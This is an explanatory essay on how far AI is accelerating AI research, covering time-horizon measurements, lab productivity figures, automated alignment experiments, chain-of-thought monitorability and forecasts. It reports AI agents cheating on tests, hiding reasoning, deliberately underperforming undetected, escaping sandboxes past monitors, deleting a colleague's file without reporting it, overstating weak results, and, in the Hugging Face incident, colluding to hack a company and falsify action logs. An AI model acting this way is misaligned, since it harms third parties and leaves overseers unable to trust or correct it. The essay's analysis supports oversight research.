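| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |
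| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The latest value comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the current doubling time as roughly 3.6 months.

The method works less well on the longest tasks, as Ajeya Cotra of METR explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). When METR tested Opus 4.6, it had few very long tasks, and it had often guessed how long people would need for them. Opus 4.6 also came close to the top of the test, so its result could barely be distinguished from a better model's. The 95% confidence interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the recent pace.

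*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks for the November update. These are hard enough that even the best models can fail, but METR still has to estimate how long people would take to complete them.

The update also includes tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, which is a kind of AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model with a one-week time horizon on checkable tasks can therefore still fail at something an experienced researcher might do in an afternoon.

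### What the companies' own figures count

In the second quarter of 2026, when Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's new code, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic recorded that its coding agent finished 76% of its most open-ended jobs without needing correction in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, a Claude model decides which jobs succeeded, so it may count some as successes despite mistakes that Claude tends to overlook.

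In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added a broader measure, the share of research and development that AI leads with only high-level supervision from people. That share rose from 1% in March to 26% by August. Campbell (2026) reported the August figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

That is a very fast rise, but 26% is still a minority of the work. If AI made that part instant and did nothing for the rest, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to about 1.35 times. The true speed-up could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if much of the AI-led work is work nobody would otherwise have bothered to do.

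OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day someone in its research organisation worked. Until June, the agents ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 (2026), in *OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究*, reports that the median researcher used about $600 of tokens a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

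These figures measure how much OpenAI uses its agents. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that the ratio counts running time rather than discoveries or productivity. An agent that runs for eight hours without making progress adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem in that time, and the total includes agents started by other agents. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise by less than such figures.

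A second account in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, is more useful because it includes success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs trained models. These results are hard to reconcile with an intern that can do several days' work, unless "under human direction" includes a lot of help.

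Naam thinks such data discredit the time-horizon charts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he estimates METR horizons from models' benchmark scores and compares them with how the same models perform on real work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data imply and 41 times as long as Google's. He estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, which he says is 133 times OpenAI's figure. OpenAI's figure must therefore be about 12 minutes.

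The 80% standard probably exaggerates the gap. Suppose 15% of real requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length, perhaps because the instructions are too vague or the data don't exist. An agent would then have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which might be possible only for very short tasks. At a 50% standard, the 46% success rate suggests a horizon of two or three hours on OpenAI's real research, which is far more than 12 minutes but still far less than a week.

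### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the progress

Coding is only part of a researcher's job. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how much an eightfold rise in code would increase research output (Kwa, 2026). The estimate assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. Under the standard formula with an elasticity of substitution of 1 between coding and other work, a researcher's output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

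The answer hardly changes if coding and other work are somewhat easier or harder to substitute for each other. If they were useful only in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only let researchers spend all their time on the other half of the job, so they would do twice as much research and need only twice as much code. Since the amount of code rose eightfold, either extra code can partly replace other work or a lot of it has little value.

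The second possibility is serious. In an early-2025 METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per job, though the estimate was very imprecise. Correcting for that would reduce Anthropic's eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and Kwa's result to about twice the output. Researchers may also use AI to write things they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching agents run and completely reworking a project's statistics for one sanity check. His best guess is that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

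Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, judging that it provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In the early-2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them about 20% slower.

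The best-known criticism of the fourfold figure comes from a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that "productivity" could mean several very different things:

- **Current work:** how much longer this week's work would have taken without AI. This figure can be huge if people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce a type of error, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't have happened without AI.
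- **Extra staff:** how many times larger the company would have to be, without AI, to get as much done.
- **Faster staff:** how many times faster everyone would have to think, type and talk, without AI, to get as much done. This is worth more than the same multiple of extra staff, because ten people don't get ten times as much done as one.

Redwood estimated the last of these at about 1.55 for Mythos Preview, with low confidence. Anthropic's poll asked about the kinds of projects people would have been working on anyway, which partly avoids the problem with the first meaning. But it doesn't measure how much faster the whole company's research went.

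Redwood also estimates the effect of faster staff on AI progress. Because research needs compute as well as labour, Redwood assumes that staff who are four times as fast improve algorithms 4^0.55 times as fast, or about 2.15 times. About two-thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms and the rest from larger training runs, so overall progress would be (2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3, or about 1.75 times as fast. With Redwood's own guess that staff are 1.55 times as fast, the same formula gives about 1.2.

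Staff would have to become about 5.3 times as fast to double the overall pace, but this figure depends heavily on the exponent. Redwood also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the requirement would then be about 21 times with the first or 3.7 times with the second. Anthropic had said that a doubling would need roughly ten times the gain it was seeing, which would mean staff working about 40 times as fast if the fourfold figure is the right starting point. Redwood is very sceptical of this. Much of the argument about staff productivity is therefore about the experiment bottleneck, where the available data can't settle how well labour substitutes for compute.

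### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A small METR team then spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team examined the performance of released and unreleased models, along with training compute, staff numbers and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. The main public evidence is a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, reported in EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, but thought other causes had probably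 mattered more in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. The public also can't check much of the key evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative because it said the material could help competitors. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

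If AI has doubled the pace of progress, people must be working much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how much faster, though Cotra took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. In Cotra's estimate, algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast, because they are only one source of progress. Labour and experimental compute contribute about equally to algorithms, so labour would have to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from its internal models.

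These numbers are far above Redwood's 1.55, but that was a guess about a model from the spring, and Anthropic's newer models may have helped much more. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so the result surprised even some people who follow the subject closely.

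But the disagreement is much smaller if the acceleration was 1.4 times rather than 2. By Redwood's formula, staff would then need to be only about 2.4 times as fast, close to Kwa's estimate from July. The public evidence can't really distinguish between these cases. METR's judgement still deserves more weight than a staff poll, because its team saw the internal data and had no models to sell. AI is probably now speeding up Anthropic's progress noticeably, but an exact doubling is much less certain.

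A doubling matters partly because Anthropic has adopted it as a warning threshold. The threshold in its safety policy is progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In April 2026 the company said it was well short of this. By November it was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold.

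### Research with a fixed goal

AI does its most impressive research work when someone has already defined success. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

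This is a small version of a real research job. The model has an idea, tries it, times the result and tries again. It can see immediately from the run time whether an idea worked, so it can discard a thousand bad ideas quickly. Anthropic's agents also had a clear score to aim for when they beat two human researchers on a safety problem. But a researcher choosing next year's training method may have to wait weeks for one ambiguous result.

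In another study, Anthropic looked for signs of judgement in models, using real sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It picked 129 moments where the researcher was about to take a detour. Models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then decided whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

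The improvement is some evidence that models are getting better at small research decisions. But 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the study deliberately used moments where the person had chosen badly. Suppose researchers choose badly in one decision out of ten. A model could improve on 64% of those decisions and still do more harm than good if it replaced an eighth of the researchers' good choices with choices as bad as the ones it improved. To compare the model with the researchers, we also need to know how it does on decisions where they chose well.

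### Research without one

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research that had no score to improve. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The findings weren't public, so the agents couldn't look them up. For each question, an agent had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. It had six days, $3,000 to run the model, further credit for experiments, and full use of a computer and the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers.

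The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They said the choice of data and experiments was unprincipled and the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

The agents' initial ideas were close to those of the human authors. But the agents tested these ideas on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand, and when the ideas failed, they presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They finished with hours to spare and over half of the $3,000 unspent, even though the instructions encouraged them to use it.

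The agents also had plenty of warning. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to get feedback from AI reviewers, and across dozens of rounds those reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text, whereas a good researcher would have run better experiments.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But bias is unlikely to explain results this bad, because the AI reviewers had raised many of the same complaints. GPT-5.6 Sol, a different model running with different tools in OpenAI's Codex, repeated nearly all the failures on one of the papers.

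Developers have since released better models, but there are signs that the weakness remains. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings, much like the agents in the NeurIPS experiment.

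Anthropic thinks this kind of failure may not slow progress much. It argues that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most of the work in between is scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If AI does that work, each person can steer far more of it, so research speeds up even if AI never develops good research taste.

This is a fair reason not to treat a rejected conference paper as proof that AI can't accelerate research. But the agents used poor data, stuck with a dead end and misjudged how much time they had, and they could make the same mistakes in routine research. A person supervising a few agents can catch these mistakes, but that gets harder as the number of agents grows. Anthropic itself expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it.

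### How far systems have got with Dietterich's four steps

Epoch AI has drafted a list of more than sixty tasks that make up AI research, in six categories, and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A scale suits the evidence better than a yes or no because automation varies by task. AI now does most of the coding at Anthropic, much of the monitoring of training runs at OpenAI, and nearly all the work of improving the score on a fixed metric once someone has set it. People still choose the problems, decide what evidence would answer them, and recognise when to give up on an approach.

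The first step in Dietterich's account of what an intelligence explosion requires is to conduct experiments on the world. AI systems clearly do this when the experiment runs on a computer, as most AI research does, though people usually choose the question.

His second step was to discover regularities that allow a shortcut. The 52-fold speed-up suggests that models can find shortcuts when they get quick and reliable feedback. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment, which had no score to guide them, made little progress on their questions.

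The third step was to design and implement new devices and algorithms that use those discoveries. Today's systems do part of this. Kirgis and colleagues mention OpenAI's July 2026 statement that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. This is useful, but it is much less than designing a better successor.

The last step, which Dietterich considered the dangerous one, was to give the offspring autonomy and resources. Agents at both companies already start other agents and give them work, but those are usually copies of existing models, running on computers that people provide. At OpenAI, people still decide whether to scale up, pause or release a new system. Giving systems autonomy and resources depends less on their ability than the other steps do, so a company could do it before its systems were good at choosing research.

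## Can people keep control of AI systems as they improve?

Giving AI systems more autonomy is much less dangerous if people can see what they are doing and step in when something goes wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before their release, writes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that "alignment is not solved". Developers can't yet guarantee that a system will behave as intended, so keeping control of it depends a great deal on catching bad behaviour in time.

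### Models that write down less of their reasoning

Most of today's models work through a hard problem by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Agents do so much that people can't realistically follow it without help from more AI, as a researcher points out in Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Developers therefore use other models as monitors, which read an agent's reasoning, the record of its actions, or both, and flag anything that looks wrong.

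Reading a model's reasoning helps only if the model has to write down its plans and doesn't adjust the text to suit the reader. AISI's tests suggest that both conditions are less secure than they were. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. No earlier model in the tests had solved problems that would take the student more than about six minutes.

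*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a wider set of tasks and estimates that the model's time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solves nearly all of the tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

In forty minutes of silent reasoning, a model may be able to decide to cut a corner without leaving a written trace of the decision, but that isn't enough time to plan something as complicated as corrupting a training run.

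AISI also told models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI doesn't report how often models do this in ordinary use, without an explicit instruction.

In a third test, AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what an agent can reach. The monitor saw only the agents' actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, and it refused in 64% of its runs overall. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all its runs there. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched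 off, so the result measures the model's ability to evade a monitor, not its inclination to. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

Models are also getting harder to test because they often suspect they are being tested. In one set of pre-release runs, Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility 96% of the time. OpenAI found that its agents write much less of their reasoning when told they are being monitored. Good behaviour under these conditions is therefore weaker evidence that a model will behave well elsewhere.

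The developers' own findings are largely consistent with AISI's. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI responded by monitoring all of the model's tool use for outside customers, which takes significant compute.

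OpenAI says it didn't set out to make Astra write less. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a paper from the company, suggests how this could happen anyway. Models that are better at predicting text after pre-training can do more without written steps. Reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) and training on text from other models can both make a model better at controlling what it writes. Pachocki and colleagues conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. If so, developers may have to give up some performance to keep that reasoning readable.

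AISI expected some of this. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might erode. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties useful for monitoring were weakening faster than they had anticipated. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against behaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

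### How often do agents cheat?

Much of the bad behaviour that monitors look for is reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the job properly. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The test has 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting what it had done.

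The figures below vary widely. Some come from a Ukrainian report on the launch, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
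| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Among three Google models, the highest cheating rate is almost eight times the lowest, so frequent cheating isn't an unavoidable result of building a capable model. But if a company automated its research with agents that did a million tasks a day and cheated as often as GPT-6.2 Astra did here, they would cheat on 8,000 of those tasks. The real number could be higher, because a test can count only the cheating that somebody notices.

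Cheating also makes capability measurements less reliable, because a model that exploits a flaw in a test can seem to have a skill it lacks. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 in cybersecurity tests.

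Cheating is more worrying if it spreads beyond tests and scores. InternetUA mentions August 2026 research by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. A developer that accidentally rewards a shortcut may therefore be teaching the model to misbehave more broadly.

### What the attack on Hugging Face shows about aims

In the most serious case so far, OpenAI agents that were cheating on a test ended up hacking another company. In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking skill. Roughly 1,200 of them contacted each other through a makeshift message board, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a Redwood Research scientist investigate, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and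 collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to complete by the permitted method. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. More than 90% of the 533 agents using the message board during the attack quickly joined in. They often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but they wanted to help their "peers".

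Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful of the AI agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. One agent did not delete or restart Hugging Face's systems because of the "huge ethical risks", but it kept using the access the group had gained.

At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' data showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% inserted false entries, all of which looked to the investigators like small tests. In the cases they examined, the agents' stated reason was always to fool the scorer rather than people. The agents also didn't seem interested in altering their written reasoning, which plainly showed their plans.

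This is strong evidence that agents will knowingly break rules, cooperate in large numbers and falsify records to get a score, but much weaker evidence that they want lasting power or to harm anyone. A system trying to deceive its developers over the long term would have had a strong motive to hide its reasoning too.

The distinction is only partly reassuring, because an agent with a narrow aim still sought access it wasn't supposed to have and tried to hide evidence. Those are the kinds of intermediate steps we would expect if the argument from instrumental convergence is right. Thorstad's question about how far such systems would go remains open. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. One researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases,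 which might explain some of the behaviour.

About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an internal prototype. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* stresses that the company never meant to release it. That limits what the incident implies about the models customers use, although the other 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available. The prototype's internal status is less reassuring about an intelligence explosion, because the newest internal systems would do the research. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra calls the incident "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last one people get.

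In August, AISI reported that agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during one of its own cybersecurity tests, going well beyond their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) says the institute responded by stopping its riskiest tests, tightening its control of internet access, monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidering how it designed them. By 1 October it could resume most of the work.

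That is roughly how correction should work, and it took a month or two. If AI progress were ten times as fast, AI would advance as much during the same repair as it now does in 10 to 20 months, unless AI sped up the repair too.

### How a flaw could pass from one generation to the next

A flawed model can pass its flaws to the next generation without deliberate sabotage, because it might write its successor's training code, produce training examples or judge other models' answers. For instance, if it tends to accept sloppy work, it could reward sloppiness in the next model.

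Suppose, for illustration, that each new generation has a 10% chance of acquiring a serious flaw, and that the developer's checks miss a fifth of such flaws. Each generation then has a 2% chance of acquiring a serious flaw that goes undetected. If undetected flaws persist in all later generations, the tenth generation has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98^10) of having at least one.

The result changes a great deal if the quality of the checks changes along the way:

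| Share of new flaws that the checks miss | Chance of a hidden flaw after ten generations |
|---|---|
| Halves each generation, starting at 20% | about 4% |
| Stays at 20% | about 18% |
| Rises by 5 percentage points each generation, from 20% to 65% | about 35% |

AI might improve the checks by reviewing more code and designing better tests, as in the top row. The bottom row shows what might happen if models keep getting harder to monitor and nothing makes up for it.

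The example is too pessimistic in one way, because later checks may catch a flaw that an earlier one missed. Suppose each new round of checks has a 50% chance of finding and removing an inherited flaw. Even if the checks still miss a fifth of new flaws, the chance that the tenth generation has a hidden flaw falls from 18% to about 4%. But this works only if the flaw hasn't affected the checker. If a flawed model helps check its successor and always overlooks its own flaw, the chance goes back up to 18%.

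Adding more AI reviewers may not help much either, if they share the same blind spots. When Anthropic ran an automated Claude reviewer on its old code, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company's engineers had missed these bugs, so the result is useful. Five reviewers that each caught a third of the bugs independently would together catch about 87%. But five copies of the same model would probably catch many of the same bugs, so together they might not catch many more than one copy would.

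A flaw can also grow from one generation of models to the next. If a model cheats on 1% of its tasks, and each generation's influence on training makes the next cheat 20% more often, the tenth successor would cheat on about 6%. If the developer's corrections also remove 30% of the cheating in each generation, the rate would instead fall by 16% each time, to below 0.2% by the tenth successor. The result depends on whether corrections remove more cheating than each generation's influence adds, and nobody has measured either effect over many generations.

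Low cheating rates in the latest OpenAI models suggest that developers can train out much of this behavior. But the same models have also become better at controlling what they reveal, so a falling rate could mean either that agents are cheating less or that they are cheating in ways nobody notices. For scenarios as simple as a deleted file, the first explanation seems more likely. It would be much harder to be sure about a model that helps design its own successor's training.

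### An experiment in automated safety research

The main hope for keeping up with AI as it improves is that AI will do safety research in addition to capability research. In April 2026 Anthropic tested this idea on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People may one day be in the weaker model's position, judging the work of systems that know more than they do.

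The experiment used two small, publicly available Qwen models, one as a weak teacher and the other as a strong student. The student scored 0 if it did no better than its teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would have after training on correct answers. If the teacher got 60% of questions right and a student trained on correct answers got 80%, a score of 0.5 would mean that the student trained by the weak teacher got 70%.

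Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. In the made-up example, that would bring the student to about 65%. AI agents then worked for five more days, 800 hours in total, and recovered 97%, which would bring the student to about 79%. The agents cost about $18,000 in computing, or $22 per agent-hour.

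Anthropic set up nine agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. Each agent had a workspace, a deliberately vague starting direction, and access to a shared forum and a server that scored its attempts. The agents came up with hypotheses and designed all the experiments themselves.

This result is impressive, but the agents had perhaps seven times as long as the two people, who would have put in over 100 hours between them if they worked normal days for a week. The agents could also start from what the people had already achieved. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which removes much of the difficulty of research.

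The winning method also produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic applied it to Claude Sonnet, a production-scale model, gentic.news reports. The agents had become very good at raising the score on two particular small models. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), reports that they also found ways to game the scoring.

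Anthropic's follow-up in August, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, partly answered the objection about transfer. Claude trained models to do better on public tests of faults such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times as large, and it beat ideas from experienced researchers. So automated safety research can find methods that carry over to larger models, at least when the difference in size is modest. It still depends on a test that measures the right thing, and Anthropic calls measuring success in alignment research "enormously challenging".

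### Can safety research keep up with capability research?

Anyone can check whether a training program is faster by timing it, no matter who wrote it. It is much harder to tell whether a model has become honest or has only learned to pass tests of honesty, especially if it often suspects it is being tested. AI agents do best when someone has already defined success, as the rejected conference papers showed, so they may speed up capability work before safety work.

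Safety research also needs a checker that people can trust. A careless or dishonest AI researcher working on capabilities will often produce a model that works poorly, but one working on safety could produce a falsely reassuring test result. That mistake might stay hidden until the system was in a position to do harm.

The Hugging Face investigation shows how awkward it can be to use AI to investigate AI. Wijk and colleagues had six days in OpenAI's offices to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. That would have been infeasible without AI analysis, and they used roughly $400,000 worth of it. But the agents doing the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack. These agents wrote over a thousand pages, often missed the most important findings and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were examining. The investigators noticed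 no lies in the analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have detected any.

AI-assisted safety research is still worth doing, since the investigators learned far more with unreliable help than they could have without it. They also checked what they could by hand. People can often test an AI system's work without understanding every step. Anthropic, for example, discovered the limits of its agents' April result by trying the method on another model. It could do this because it had correct answers to compare with, which might not be available when a system is much more capable than its supervisors.

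Spot checks can also catch sabotage when it is widespread. Suppose agents produce 10,000 research results and sabotage 1% of them. A person who examines 300 at random has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one sabotaged result. But if the agents sabotage a single crucial result, the chance of seeing it is only 3%. In both cases, the person must also be able to recognise the sabotage.

The best reply to the worry about a growing gap between safety and capabilities is that a developer can choose how to divide its AI labour. Suppose a company does one unit of safety research for every nine units of capabilities research. AI then takes over both, but an hour of AI labour achieves only a third as much in safety research as in capabilities research. The company could keep the old ratio of progress by raising safety's share of the AI labour from 10% to 25%. This would take a lot of labour away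 from capabilities research, but it is feasible.

The calculation assumes that safety research is limited by a shortage of labour. But if trusted people have to do a third of the safety work, and the company can't find more of them, extra AI labour can never make safety research more than three times as fast. If capability research meanwhile becomes ten times as fast, safety research will fall behind however the company divides its AI agents, unless the company finds ways to check AI work that need less human judgement or slows capability research.

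The reply also assumes that the company wants to make the switch. Agents working on safety could be improving the next product instead, as a competitor's agents may be doing. Chan and colleagues think AI could speed up safety research, but they describe reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem. It would make sense to put a lot of AI labour into that problem early, while people can still check most of the answers.

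## What do forecasts of the timing assume?

The deadline for safety work depends on when AI takes over AI research. Published forecasts differ by years, partly because forecasters are predicting different events.

### Four dates that are easy to confuse

The first date is when AI does most AI research. By Anthropic's own measure, AI led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, so Anthropic hadn't reached this point by then.

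The second is full automation. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, calls this milestone the "superhuman AI researcher". Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than employ the best researchers in the world without AI. The group also uses an earlier milestone, the "automated coder", reached when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

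The third is the start of self-sustaining acceleration, which needs no extra staff or chips. It could begin before full automation if AI helps enough with research that people still lead, or it might never begin. Chan and colleagues think that AI hasn't yet raised productivity enough to start it, but that the newest systems are probably getting close.

The last is superintelligence. The AI Futures Project forecasts a slightly lower bar, AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks.

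The title of Lifland and colleagues' November update refers to an intelligence explosion in 2027, but their main forecast is for a superhuman AI researcher that year. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on the returns to research and the bottlenecks.

### A simple extrapolation

Many forecasts start from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in April 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reached about 40 hours, or a working week. It is the better starting point because METR could give only a minimum for Claude Mythos Preview.

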